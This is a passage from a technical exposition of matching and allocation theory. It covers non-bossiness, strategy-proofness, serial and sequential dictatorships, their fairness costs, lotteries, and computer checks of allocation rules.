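| 4 | a | d |
| 5 | a | b |

At first, school b holds student 1 and rejects student 2, who then displaces student 3 at school c. Student 3 applies to school a, which keeps 3 and 4 and rejects 5. Student 5 then displaces 1 at b, and 1 displaces 4 at a. Student 1 ends up at a with student 3.

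If student 1 instead ranks a first, then a immediately accepts students 1 and 5 and rejects student 4. Student 2 gets b and student 3 keeps c. Student 1 is again assigned to a, but now with student 5.

The proof fails here because 4's claim to a seat at school a depends on who else is there. She would be chosen ahead of 5 if 3 were at a, but not if 1 were. So a violation of her priority in the ring no longer implies one in μ′, and the argument about students at unaffected schools fails. For schools that choose students in this way, local non-bossiness needs a separate check.

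### When schools report preferences too

Kojima (2010), in *Impossibility of stable and nonbossy matching mechanisms*, proved that no rule is both stable and non-bossy. The theorem concerns markets, such as those matching doctors with hospitals, in which both sides report preferences and non-bossiness applies to both. Matsubae (2010), in *Impossibility of Stable and Non-damaging bossy Matching Mechanism*, showed that stability is incompatible even with a condition weaker than non-bossiness.

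*Theory Bossiness*, a computer-checked proof of Kojima's result in a more general model, uses three doctors and three hospitals with one position each. Doctor 1 ranks the hospitals 3, 2, 1, and doctor 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3. Hospital 1 ranks the doctors 1, 2, 3, and hospital 3 ranks them 3, 2, 1. Only the reports of doctor 2 and hospital 2 change:

| Profile | Doctor 2 reports | Hospital 2 reports | Stable assignments |
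|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1 | Nobody acceptable | Doctor 1 at hospital 1, doctor 3 at hospital 3 |
| Second | Nothing acceptable | Nobody acceptable | The one above, or doctor 1 at hospital 3 and doctor 3 at hospital 1 |
| Third | Nothing acceptable | 1, 2, 3 | Doctor 1 at hospital 3, doctor 3 at hospital 1 |

Doctor 2 and hospital 2 have no partner in any of these assignments. A stable rule has to choose one of two assignments at the second profile. If it puts doctor 1 at hospital 3, doctor 2 is bossy, because the other doctors' hospitals change when she changes her report from the first profile to the second. If it puts doctor 1 at hospital 1, hospital 2 is bossy, because the doctors' hospitals change when it changes its report from the second profile to the third.

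In school choice, priorities are fixed and only students report preferences. A change in hospital 2's ranking then corresponds to a change in the priority order, which non-bossiness for students does not cover. A stable rule can therefore satisfy non-bossiness for students by choosing the first of the two assignments at the second profile.

*When preference misreporting is Harm[less]ful?* (Afacan and Dur, 2017) shows that school-proposing deferred acceptance is non-bossy for students. Under this rule, schools offer seats in order of priority. Each student holds her best acceptable offer and rejects the others, and schools offer the rejected seats to the next students in line. The result is the stable assignment that is best for the schools and worst for the students.

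The proof in the working paper *When Manipulations are Harm[less]ful?* (2015) compares a student's report with a list that contains only the school she gets. With the short list, she immediately rejects every offer from another school. With the longer list, she eventually rejects the same offers, so the schools make the same offers to everyone else in both cases. Two reports that get her the same school therefore lead to the same outcome.

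The four-student example shows both the advantage and the drawback. School a offers its seats to students 4 and i, school b offers its seat to student k, and all three accept. Student j receives no offer, so her report does not affect the assignment.

But if j finds a unacceptable, student i can gain by falsely reporting that only b is acceptable. She then turns down a, which makes offers to j and k. Student j refuses, but k accepts and gives up b, which then offers its seat to i. Both i and k get their first choices.

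Afacan and Dur prove that under school-proposing deferred acceptance, if a student misreports and is no worse off, nobody else is worse off either. They call a rule with this property harmless. Harmlessness is stronger than non-bossiness. Immediate acceptance, for example, is non-bossy, but a student who gains by misreporting under it can harm someone else.

Student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is also strategy-proof. If the priorities contain a cycle, a school system that requires stability must choose between strategy-proofness and non-bossiness for students. More than one rule is both stable and non-bossy for students. For example, a rule could use the student-proposing version when there is no cycle and the school-proposing version otherwise. Afacan and Dur exclude such combinations by requiring that adding a student who finds every school unacceptable not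 change anyone else's assignment. School-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable and non-bossy rule that meets this condition.

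## Theorems on rules that are both strategy-proof and non-bossy

Afacan and Dur's result about school-proposing deferred acceptance is a characterization theorem, meaning that it lists some requirements and identifies every rule that meets them. Any other rule therefore violates at least one of those requirements.

How much strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together restrict the choice of rule depends mostly on how many objects an agent may receive. If each agent receives at most one, as when pupils are assigned to schools, many efficient rules satisfy both conditions. If agents can receive several, as when students choose courses, the theorems rule out almost all rules except dictatorships in which each agent takes her whole bundle in a single turn.

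### One object per agent

Pápai's hierarchical exchange rules generalize top trading cycles. Every object starts with an owner, and one agent may own several. Owners trade in cycles, and each agent leaves with one object. Anything else she owned passes to an agent who is still present, according to a plan fixed in advance. The rule is a serial dictatorship if agent 1 owns everything at the start, agent 2 inherits what agent 1 leaves, and so on. If each agent starts with one object, it is ordinary top trading cycles.

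According to Feng and Coreno, Pápai showed that these are the only efficient and group strategy-proof rules that also prevent certain deals in which two agents misreport and then swap what they receive. Pycia and Ünver dropped the condition about swaps and found a larger class, the trading cycles rules. Under these rules, an agent may be an object's broker instead of its owner, so she can trade it but cannot simply keep it.

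For example, suppose a, b and c have one seat each. Agent 2 owns b, agent 3 owns c, and agent 1 is the broker of a. Agent 1 points to whichever of b and c she prefers, and gets a only if the others take b and c. If agents 2 and 3 both rank a first, agent 1 gets whichever of b and c she prefers, its owner gets a in exchange, and the other owner keeps her object. No agent can guarantee herself a by ranking it first, whereas the initial owner of a could do so under a hierarchical exchange rule.

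Sequential dictatorships are the trading cycles rules in which one agent owns all the remaining objects at every step. Feng and Coreno show that one extra condition, pairwise tie-breaking, separates them from the other trading cycles rules. The condition requires that when two agents report the same ranking, which of them does better does not depend on the ranking the two share, though it may depend on the other agents' reports. Separate ownership violates this. If agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b, agent 1 does better when both rank a first and b second, and agent 2 does better when both rank b first and a second. Only sequential dictatorships satisfy pairwise tie-breaking together with strategy-proofness, non-bossiness and non-wastefulness. Non-wastefulness here means that nobody prefers an unassigned object to her own.

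#### From sequential to serial dictatorships

In the sequential dictatorship from the first section, agent 2 chooses second if agent 1 takes a, and otherwise agent 3 chooses second. Suppose each object has one seat and agents 2 and 3 both rank the objects a, b, c. If agent 1 has the same ranking, agent 1 takes a and agent 2 gets b. If agent 1 ranks b first instead, agent 1 takes b, agent 3 takes a, and agent 2 gets c. Agent 2 is worse off in the second case, even though agent 1 no longer competes for agent 2's favorite object.

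Feng and Coreno call the guarantee that fails here the identical-preference lower bound. A rule meets it if every agent always does at least as well as she would if everyone shared her ranking. When every agent must receive an object, serial dictatorships are the only sequential dictatorships that meet it. If agents can choose to receive nothing, some sequential dictatorships with a variable order also meet it, because an agent who takes nothing uses up no object, so later agents can change places without harm.

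Svensson showed that serial dictatorships, in which agents choose in a fixed order, are the only rules that are strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral. A rule is neutral if renaming the objects renames the outcome in the same way. This condition makes little sense for schools of different sizes, since exchanging the names of a large and a small school could place more pupils in the small one than it has seats.

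Feng and Coreno also derive serial dictatorships without assuming non-bossiness. They use strategy-proofness, non-wastefulness and a stronger form of pairwise tie-breaking: for any two agents, the same one does better whenever they report the same ranking, regardless of what that ranking is or what anyone else reports.

Most of these theorems are for objects with a single seat, but various rules still have both properties when objects have more seats. Serial dictatorships and top trading cycles with school priorities are both efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy for any capacities. Feng and Coreno also cite a test for efficiency by Demeulemeester and Klaus, whose model includes capacities. A strategy-proof and non-bossy rule is Pareto efficient exactly when it is non-wasteful and never leaves two agents who would both gain by swapping, so there is no need to check for exchanges among more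 than two agents.

### Why trading fails with several objects

An agent who can receive only one object leaves the market after trading, but an agent who can receive several stays and can choose which object to give in exchange.

Suppose agent 1 owns w and x, agent 2 owns y and z, and each must end up with two objects. At each step, each agent points to her favourite remaining object. If they point to each other's objects, they trade them, and an agent who points to her own object keeps it. Agent 1 ranks the objects y, w, z, x, and agent 2 ranks them w, x, z, y. If both are honest, agent 1 trades w for y and then x for z, so she gets {y, z}.

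If agent 1 instead reports w, y, z, x, she first keeps w. Agent 2's favourite among the remaining objects is then x, so agent 1 trades x, the object she wants least, for y. She ends up with {w, y}, her two favourites.

Feng and Coreno give a general reason for the contrast. A trade can affect an agent's own later opportunities, and if agents can have enough different preferences, group strategy-proofness requires a sequential dictatorship, in which one agent owns everything that remains at each step.

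### The theorems for several objects

Pápai's *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001) lets agents rank bundles in any way that has no ties. It shows that a rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy and satisfies citizen sovereignty if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship. Citizen sovereignty means that every possible allocation is the outcome for some profile of reports. This excludes quotas, since under a quota no profile leads to the allocation that gives one agent everything. The first agent therefore takes her favorite bundle, even if it contains all the objects.

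Under a stronger form of non-bossiness, only serial dictatorships remain. In the working-paper version, *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, Pápai (2001) compares the theorem to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategy-proof voting rule with three or more possible winners must be dictatorial. In this setting, a similar conclusion holds for every strategy-proof rule that is not bossy.

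The result holds even without strange preferences, such as those of an agent who wants two objects only as a pair. Ehlers and Klaus (2003) show in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* that sequential dictatorships are still the only efficient and group strategy-proof rules when preferences are responsive, meaning that replacing an object in a bundle with one the agent ranks higher always improves the bundle. If the rule must also never make anyone worse off when more objects become available, only serial dictatorships remain.

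Many institutions, however, set quotas, such as three courses per student. Hatfield (2009), in *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*, assumes responsive preferences and requires each agent to fill her quota exactly. The efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rules are again sequential dictatorships, and those that are also neutral are serial dictatorships. Fixed quotas keep later agents from getting nothing, but each agent still picks her whole bundle at once.

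#### Efficiency and the size of the bundles

Whether a quota rule is efficient depends on which exchanges we allow. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) gives an example with three objects in which agent 1 picks one and agent 2 receives the other two. Agent 1 values the objects at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 picks the first object, worth 11 to her, which leaves agent 2 with a pair worth 2. Both would gain by exchanging bundles, since agent 1 would then have 20 and agent 2 would have 10.

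Hatfield's model does not allow this exchange because it would change how many objects each agent has. If we allow it, and agents may value bundles this way, efficiency excludes most quotas. An earlier theorem by Pápai, which Babaioff and Manaker Morag describe, leaves only serial rules in which every agent after the first receives at most one object.

Hosseini and Larson (2019), in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, avoid the problem by assuming that agents compare bundles lexicographically. An agent who ranks a first would never trade a for b and c, so the exchange in the example cannot benefit both agents. Hosseini and Larson also compare an allocation only with others that assign the same total number of objects. Under these assumptions, the strategy-proof, non-bossy, neutral and efficient rules are exactly the serial dictatorships with quotas, for any choice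 of quotas.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag do not require efficiency, and they let the rule leave objects unallocated. They allow any set of strict preferences in which more objects are never worse, provided the set includes all lexicographic preferences and does not depend on the objects' names. The strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral rules are still exactly the serial dictatorships with quotas.

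The proof starts with lexicographic preferences. For these preferences, if the rule allocates every object, efficiency follows from the other requirements and need not be assumed. The proof then extends the result to the other preferences. For rules that leave some objects unallocated, the proof adds an imaginary agent who receives the leftover objects. The enlarged rule allocates every object, so the theorem already applies to it.

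Chernulich and Yenmez obtain the same class of rules when agents report only a ranking of single objects and the rule allocates every object. They call these rules quota serial dictatorships.

| Theorem | How agents compare bundles | Required besides strategy-proofness and non-bossiness | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* | Any strict ranking | Citizen sovereignty | Sequential dictatorships |
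| Ehlers and Klaus | Responsive | Efficiency | Sequential dictatorships |
| Hatfield | Responsive, with quotas filled exactly | Efficiency | Sequential dictatorships; serial if also neutral |
| Hosseini and Larson | Lexicographic | Neutrality, and efficiency for a fixed number of objects | Serial dictatorships with quotas |
| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | Strict, including all lexicographic preferences | Neutrality | Serial dictatorships with quotas |
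| Chernulich and Yenmez | Object by object, from a ranking of single objects | Neutrality, and every object allocated | Serial dictatorships with quotas |

Ehlers and Klaus require group strategy-proofness, which implies the two properties named in the table's heading.

### A proof for two agents and three objects

The proof of Chernulich and Yenmez's theorem is short and easy to follow with two agents and objects a, b and c. One bundle is at least as good as another if we can match each object in the second with a different object in the first that the agent likes at least as much. A rule is strategy-proof if reporting honestly always gets an agent a bundle at least as good as any she could get by lying.

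Suppose the rule gives a and c to agent 1 and b to agent 2 when both agents report the ranking a, b, c. We write this pattern as 1, 2, 1, listing who gets the first, second and third objects. Neutrality implies that the same pattern holds whenever the agents report the same ranking, so agent 1 gets the first and third objects in that ranking.

We now show that the rule must be a draft in which agent 1 picks first and third and agent 2 picks second. The agents disagree if, for example, agent 1 ranks the objects c, b, a and agent 2 ranks them a, b, c. In the draft, agent 1 would then take c, agent 2 would take a, and agent 1 would take b.

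At the profile where both agents report c, a, b, the order of these picks, the pattern gives {b, c} to agent 1 and a to agent 2, which is the draft's outcome. We need to move from this profile to the actual one without changing the outcome.

First, agent 1 changes her ranking from c, a, b to c, b, a. Neither object in her bundle {b, c} falls below an object it was ranked above, so strategy-proofness implies that she keeps the bundle. The argument is the same as for single objects in the first step of the equivalence proof.

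Non-bossiness now implies that agent 2 keeps a. Agent 2 can then switch from c, a, b to a, b, c, and the same argument applies. The rule therefore gives the draft's outcome at the actual profile.

This works for every profile because an agent who picks an object ranks it above everything picked later. Her own objects therefore never fall when she switches from the order of the picks to her actual ranking.

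The last pattern to rule out is 1, 2, 1. Suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a. If agent 1 reports truthfully, she takes a, agent 2 takes b, and agent 1 gets c. If she instead reports b, a, c, she takes b, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 gets a. She ends up with {a, b} instead of {a, c}, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

The pattern 2, 1, 2 fails in the same way. The other six of the eight possible patterns are the quota serial dictatorships, in which each agent makes all her picks in a row.

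With two agents, this proof does not need to assume non-bossiness, because the rule allocates every object and agent 2 gets whatever agent 1 does not. With three agents, agent 1 can keep her bundle while the other two divide the remaining objects differently, so the proof needs non-bossiness to move from one agent's switch to the next.

### The cost in fairness

Quota serial dictatorships can be very unequal. Suppose two fans share tickets to 19 games, with nine tickets for one and ten for the other, and both rank the games in the same order. If the fan with nine tickets chooses first, she takes the nine best games and leaves the ten worst. If the games are worth 19 points, 18 points, and so on down to 1, she gets 135 points and the other fan gets 55. If they instead took turns, starting with the same fan and reversing the order every round, each would get 95.

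A common standard for such problems is envy-freeness up to one object. It allows an agent to envy another's bundle only if removing some single object from that bundle would end her envy. The second fan's envy would remain, because removing the best game still leaves eight that are better than any of hers.

Chernulich and Yenmez show that every quota serial dictatorship fails this standard when at least two agents receive more than one object. Their characterization extends this result to every non-wasteful, neutral, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule.

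Babaioff and Manaker Morag obtain a similar result for rules that may leave objects unallocated. If each agent values a bundle at the sum of its objects' values, a strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral rule that is envy-free up to one object can allocate at most one more object than there are agents. With five agents and 1,000 objects, such a rule would leave at least 994 unallocated.

An agent's maximin share is the value she could guarantee herself by dividing the objects into as many bundles as there are agents and taking the worst one. With five agents and 1,000 objects, no strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral rule can guarantee every agent more than 1/498 of her maximin share. The best such rule lets the first four agents pick one object each and gives the last agent the other 996.

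For example, suppose the fourth agent values three objects at 498 each and the other 997 at about 1 each. Her maximin share is about 498, because she could divide the objects into three bundles with one valuable object each and two bundles with at least 498 ordinary objects each. If the first three agents take the valuable objects, she gets an object worth about 1. By contrast, a rule that is neutral and non-bossy but not strategy-proof can guarantee half the maximin share.

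#### How much of the cost is due to non-bossiness

The theorems combine several requirements, and non-bossiness is not always the one that causes the unfairness. With two agents, any rule that allocates every object is automatically non-bossy, so dropping that requirement does not make fairer rules possible. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that if both agents receive at least two objects, no neutral rule that allocates everything can be both strategy-proof and envy-free up to one object. This holds even if strategy-proofness excludes only lies that lead to a bundle the agent is certain to prefer.

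Without neutrality, a rule for two agents and four objects can be strategy-proof, non-bossy and envy-free up to one object. One such rule splits the objects into the fixed pairs {a, b} and {c, d}. Agent 1 takes her favourite from the first pair, agent 2 takes hers from the second, and each gets what the other leaves. The rule is not neutral because it matters which objects are in the same pair. However, Chernulich and Yenmez report a result by Amanatidis and colleagues that no strategy-proof rule allocating five or more objects between two agents with additive values is envy-free up to one object.

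With three agents, giving up non-bossiness can make a difference. Chernulich and Yenmez describe a rule that, for five objects, gives agent 1 her favourite and divides the rest into two pools, the first containing her second and third choices and the second containing her last two. Agents 2 and 3 each take one object from each pool, with agent 2 choosing first from the first pool and agent 3 choosing first from the second.

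Suppose agents 2 and 3 both rank the objects a, b, c, d, e. The outcome depends on agent 1's report as follows:

| Agent 1's report | Pools | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | {b, c} and {d, e} | a | b and e | c and d |
| a, d, e, b, c | {d, e} and {b, c} | a | c and d | b and e |

Agent 1 keeps a, but the other two agents exchange their entire bundles, so the rule is bossy. It is also neutral, strategy-proof and envy-free up to one object, and it allocates every object. Non-bossiness therefore excludes a rule here that is fairer than any it allows. It is an open question whether such rules exist when there are at least three agents and each receives two or more objects.

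Another approach is to limit which objects agents compare. Caspari studies booster drafts, which divide the objects into separate pools, run a serial dictatorship in each and reverse the picking order from one pool to the next. If agents care about each pool separately, for example when each fan is to attend one game a month, they cannot gain by lying. Caspari shows that the outcomes are fair and efficient if the designer chooses the pools well, and that under mild further conditions every strategy-proof rule in this setting is a variation of a booster draft. Chernulich and Yenmez warn that fairness within each pool does not guarantee fairness between whole bundles when agents compare objects from different pools.

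### Showing that the theorem needs non-bossiness

A requirement in a characterization might be redundant because the others imply it. To show that it is not, authors look for a rule that violates it but satisfies the others. If such a rule exists and lies outside the class that the theorem characterizes, the theorem would be false without the requirement.

For their theorem on sequential dictatorships, Feng and Coreno use their bossy rule from the first section, in which the order of agents 2 and 3 depends on whether agent 1 ranks an object x second. The rule is strategy-proof and non-wasteful. It also satisfies pairwise tie-breaking, because agent 1 chooses first and so always does better than anyone who reports the same ranking, and if agents 2 and 3 report the same ranking, agent 1's report alone determines which of them does better. But the rule is not a sequential dictatorship, because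 it is bossy.

The same rule treats x differently from the other objects, so it also violates neutrality and does not show that non-bossiness is necessary in Svensson's theorem. Babaioff and Manaker Morag suggest a rule that is strategy-proof, neutral and bossy. The first agent gets her favourite objects up to her quota, and the rule then fills the other agents' quotas in order, using the first agent's ranking. With one object each, agent 2 gets agent 1's second choice and agent 3 gets agent 1's third. Nobody can gain by lying, because agent 1 already gets her favourite and the rule ignores the other reports.

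Such a list also includes an example rule for each of the other requirements. Babaioff and Manaker Morag use a rule that gives agents their worst bundles to show that strategy-proofness is necessary for their theorem, and a rule that always chooses the same allocation to show that neutrality is necessary.

Feng and Coreno note that non-bossiness is redundant when there are only two agents, because their other requirements already lead to serial dictatorships.

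### Lotteries

Random serial dictatorship treats agents equally in advance by drawing the order in which they choose, with every order equally likely. A random rule is non-bossy if an agent who changes her report without changing her own chance of getting each object cannot change anyone else's chances.

Hosseini and Larson cite a theorem by Sophie Bade that a uniform lottery over strategy-proof and non-bossy rules is non-bossy. Suppose each agent gets one object, and an agent's new report gives her the same chance of getting each object as her old one. Because each rule in the lottery is strategy-proof, her old report gets her an object that she ranked, in that report, at least as high as the one her new report gets her. If she ranked it strictly higher under even one rule, her overall chances would differ. Both reports therefore get her the same object under each rule, and because each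 rule is non-bossy, everyone else's object is also unchanged.

This argument depends on strategy-proofness. Without it, a coin toss between two non-bossy rules can be bossy. Suppose there are three agents and three objects. Under one rule, agent 1 gets her first choice, and then agent 2 chooses before agent 3. Under the other, agent 1 gets her second choice, and then agent 3 chooses before agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 both rank the objects a, b, c. Agent 1 gets a or b with equal probability whether she reports a, b, c or b, a, c. But agent 2 gets b or c after the first report, and a or c after the second.

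Bade proved that if agents are assigned at random to the roles in any efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule for houses with one occupant each, then every assignment of houses has the same probability as under random serial dictatorship.

For instance, suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the houses a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. We can draw the order in which they choose, or we can give each agent a random house and let them trade through top trading cycles:

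| Agents 1, 2, 3 get | Orders of choice | Houses that agents 1, 2, 3 start with | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c | 1/6 |
| a, c, b | 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | a, c, b or b, c, a | 1/3 |
| b, a, c | 2, 1, 3 | b, a, c | 1/6 |
| c, a, b | 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | c, a, b or c, b, a | 1/3 |

So the choice among rules for one object per agent matters only if agents have different claims, such as existing tenancies or school priorities. If a lottery assigns all the roles, a designer can choose the simplest rule without changing anyone's chances.

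Some bossy rules produce the same lottery, such as the one in which the first agent's ranking sets the order of the other two. Each agent is equally likely to have the first role, and whatever she reports, the other two are then equally likely to be next. Non-bossiness is therefore sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary.

The equivalence covers only lotteries over the roles in a single rule, so it does not prove that random serial dictatorship is the only random rule with good properties. A result from February 2026 shows that random serial dictatorship is not the only random rule that meets the requirements, even when non-bossiness is added to them.

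Hosseini and Larson show that when agents receive several objects by picking in a random order with quotas, no agent envies another's chances, provided that agents compare lotteries lexicographically. This means that an agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of giving her her favourite object, and considers the next object only if those chances are equal. An agent can still envy another after the order is drawn. If two agents with the same ranking of four objects pick two each, both have an equal chance of going first, but whoever does takes the best two.

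## Checking a rule by computer

With finitely many agents and objects, a rule is a finite table, so a program can decide whether it is non-bossy by checking every row. The result holds only for the number of agents, the capacities and the priorities that the program used, so a rule that passes with four students may be bossy with five.

### The test

1. Choose an agent i and a list R₋ᵢ of reports for the others.
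2. Run the rule once for each ranking that agent i could submit.
3. Sort the resulting allocations into groups by what agent i receives.
4. If a group contains two different allocations, stop. The rule is bossy, and the two reports behind these allocations are the counterexample.
5. Otherwise, go on to the next agent or list. If none is left, the rule is non-bossy.

In the earlier example of deferred acceptance with four students, where school a has two seats and school b has one, we can keep the reports of students 4, i and k and vary only j's:

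| Student j's report | j gets | i gets | k gets | 4 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, ∅ or a, ∅, b or b, a, ∅ | nothing | a | b | a |
| b, ∅, a or ∅, a, b or ∅, b, a | nothing | b | a | a |

All six reports fall into one group, because j gets nothing after each of them. The group contains two allocations, so the program stops.

Two schools and the outside option make three alternatives, so each student has 3! = 6 possible rankings, and there are 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles for the four students. For each student, there are 6³ = 216 lists of the others' reports. Each list gives a batch of six allocations, one for each ranking the student could report, so there are 4 × 216 = 864 batches and 5,184 entries to sort. The program needs to run the rule only 1,296 times, because each profile appears in four batches, one for each student. Comparing every pair of reports in each batch would take 864 × 15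 = 12,960 comparisons.

With these priorities, ten of the 864 batches show that deferred acceptance is bossy. Student i is the bossy student in five of them and student j in the other five. Students 4 and k are never bossy. Each has the highest priority at one school and the lowest at the other, so only the school where they cannot displace anybody can reject them.

#### Sorting by welfare

If a rule assigns numbered seats, the program should delete the numbers before step 3. Then, if agents rank the objects strictly, sorting by object is the same as sorting by welfare.

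If agents can be indifferent between objects, the sorting key depends on the agent's true ranking. For each true ranking, the program must collect every report that leaves her as well off as a truthful one, and check that these reports also leave everyone else as well off as the truthful one does. In the earlier example with alphabetical tie-breaking, agent 1 helps agent 2 by switching between two objects she likes equally. The program detects this if it sorts by welfare, because the two outcomes then fall in the same group, but misses it if it sorts by object.

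Allowing ties also enlarges the table, because three alternatives then have 13 possible rankings instead of six. Four students therefore have 13⁴ = 28,561 profiles.

### Making the task smaller

If ten students each rank five alternatives, there are 120¹⁰ possible profiles, or about 6 × 10²⁰. A computer that ran the rule a billion times a second would need almost 20,000 years to run it on all of them.

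Checking a rule takes less time if the rule is symmetric, meaning that renaming the objects only renames the outcome. With five schools of equal size and no outside option, we can assume that student 1 ranks them alphabetically, which cuts the running time by a factor of 120, to about 160 years. Rules for schools with different sizes or priorities usually lack this symmetry.

Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, study random rules, which can also treat agents symmetrically. With five agents and five houses there are about 25 billion profiles, or about 1.9 million if we count profiles as the same when they differ only in the names of agents and houses.

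Gibbard showed that a rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by swapping two neighbouring objects in her ranking. For strategy-proof deterministic rules, neighbouring swaps are also enough to test non-bossiness. Suppose two reports both give an agent x. She can get from one to the other through neighbouring swaps by moving x to the top, reordering the other objects, and moving x down to its new position. No object above x in either report is on her menu, the set of objects she can get by changing her report, so she gets x at every step. If none of these swaps changes anyone else's assignment, then switching from the first report to the second doesn't either. With five alternatives and the other agents' reports fixed, an agent has 120 possible reports, which form 240 neighbouring pairs out of 7,140 pairs in all.

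The test that raises the kept object to the top is useful for checking one profile at a time. For a strategy-proof rule, we run the rule at the profile and then once more for each agent, moving the object she received to the top of her list and sorting the rest alphabetically. If anyone's assignment changes, the rule is bossy. For ten students this takes 11 runs, while trying every other report by every student would take 1,191. Checking the whole rule this way still means going through every profile.

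The equivalence theorem saves more work in a test of group strategy-proofness. Applying the definition directly takes about 1.7 million comparisons, because all four students might lie at once and each of the 1,296 profiles must be compared with all the others. Testing strategy-proofness and non-bossiness instead requires checking only the 25,920 changes by one student at a time.

Root and Ahn reduce the problem to rules for two agents. Fix everyone else's report, and call two objects compatible if the remaining two-agent rule can give one to the first agent and the other to the second. The full rule is group strategy-proof exactly when every such two-agent rule works as follows:

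- Each agent's favourite is the object she ranks highest among those she can get under the two-agent rule. If the two favourites are compatible, both agents get them.
- If not, one agent is the "local dictator". She gets her favourite, and the other agent gets the best object compatible with it.
- The two favourites determine who the local dictator is. If one favourite changes and the new pair is also incompatible, the dictator stays the same.

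With four students and three alternatives, there are 216 two-agent rules to check. Each has at most nine pairs of favourites, so we can describe it completely by listing the compatible pairs and naming a dictator for the others. But the number of two-agent rules grows exponentially with the number of students.

### What random samples can show

When the table is too large, a program can test randomly chosen batches. A single bossy batch proves that the rule is bossy, because it contains a counterexample that anyone can check. In the deferred acceptance example, 60 random batches have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the ten bossy ones, and 200 have about a 90% chance.

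A sample without a counterexample proves much less. If 1,000 random batches contain no counterexample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all batches are bossy, but non-bossiness requires that none are. Suppose a rule for ten students and five alternatives is a serial dictatorship except at one profile, where the last two students swap their different objects. This rule is bossy because an earlier student can undo the swap by reordering objects she doesn't get. But a random batch includes that profile with probability 1/120⁹, so the chance that a billion batches include it is only about one in five billion.

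*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) points out that non-bossiness says a certain kind of deviation does not exist, so a rule that is non-bossy for all possible preferences is also non-bossy for any smaller set of them. Any violation found in a sample of preferences is therefore a violation of the full requirement.

This does not hold for the weak version of non-bossiness in the same paper. Under that version, an agent may be able to change the outcome by lying without making herself worse off, as long as the same lie would make her worse off if the others had different preferences. A sample might leave out those preferences, so a rule could fail in the sample and still satisfy the requirement when all preferences are considered.

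### Searching through all rules

The programs described so far test a given rule. Klaus used a computer to search all possible rules for small markets with two types of houses, in which each agent owns one house and cares only about the type of house they receive.

Ma proved that if every house is different, top trading cycles is the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational, meaning that nobody gets a house she likes less than her own. Klaus shows that this result does not hold for identical houses, even if the rule must also be group strategy-proof, non-bossy and consistent. Consistency here applies only when the agents who leave take, as a group, exactly the houses they owned.

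#### The five-agent rule

The example has three houses of type a, owned by agents 1, 2 and 3, and two of type b, owned by agents 4 and 5. Klaus starts from top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking, where each agent breaks ties in favor of her own house. Agents 1 and 2 rank agent 4's house above agent 5's, and agent 3 does the opposite. Agent 4 ranks the a-houses by owner in the order 1, 3, 2, and agent 5 ranks them in the order 1, 2, 3.

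The new rule differs from this one only when all five agents are present and each prefers the type she doesn't own:

| Agent | Own type | Top trading cycles gives her | Klaus's rule gives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4's house (b) | her own house (a) |
| 2 | a | 5's house (b) | 4's house (b) |
| 3 | a | her own house (a) | 5's house (b) |
| 4 | b | 1's house (a) | 3's house (a) |
| 5 | b | 2's house (a) | 2's house (a) |

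To check non-bossiness, we need only compare this profile with the five profiles in which one agent changes her report. If agent 1 reports that she prefers type a, top trading cycles still gives the assignment in the last column. If any other agent reports that she prefers her own type, she gets a house of that type instead of the other, so her own assignment changes and non-bossiness does not apply.

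The same comparisons show that no agent can gain by lying alone, and Klaus extends the argument to groups. The outcome is also efficient, because only agent 1 misses her preferred type and both b-houses belong to agents who want them.

No top trading cycles rule with fixed tie-breaking always gives every agent the same type as Klaus's rule. Suppose one did. When only agent 5 prefers her own type, one b-house is left for agents 1, 2 and 3, and Klaus's rule gives it to agent 1. Top trading cycles gives it to the agent whose house agent 4 ranks first among the a-houses, so agent 4 must rank agent 1's house first. Likewise, agent 5 must rank agent 1's house first among the a-houses, because of the profile at which only agent 4 prefers her own type. When everyone prefers the other type, agents 4 and 5 then both point to agent 1, who trades immediately and gets a b-house, whereas under Klaus's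 rule she keeps her a-house.

Klaus traces the failure to the reports agents can submit. Proofs of Ma's theorem use reports in which an agent's first choice is the house she receives and her second choice is her own. She cannot submit such a report if either house has an identical copy.

#### The search for smaller examples

Each agent has two possible rankings, so five agents have 32 profiles. But with three a-houses and two b-houses, there are ten ways to distribute the types at each profile, so there are 10³² possible rules, even if we ignore which individual house each agent gets.

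Klaus's program first lists the individually rational and efficient distributions at each profile. It then creates a yes-or-no variable for each one to record whether the rule chooses it. Exactly one variable per profile must be "yes".

Further constraints impose group strategy-proofness. For every two profiles, they forbid a pair of distributions if moving from the first profile to the second would benefit at least one agent in the market and harm none of the agents whose preferences differ between the profiles. The agent who benefits need not change her report, because she can join the group and report honestly.

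A satisfiability solver, which is a program that looks for values meeting a list of logical constraints, finds one rule. The program then excludes that rule and runs the solver again, until no more rules exist. Separately, it runs top trading cycles with every tie-breaking order in which agents rank themselves first, and compares the two lists:

| Owners of a-houses and b-houses | Profiles | Rules from top trading cycles | All rules that meet the constraints |
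|---|---|---|---|
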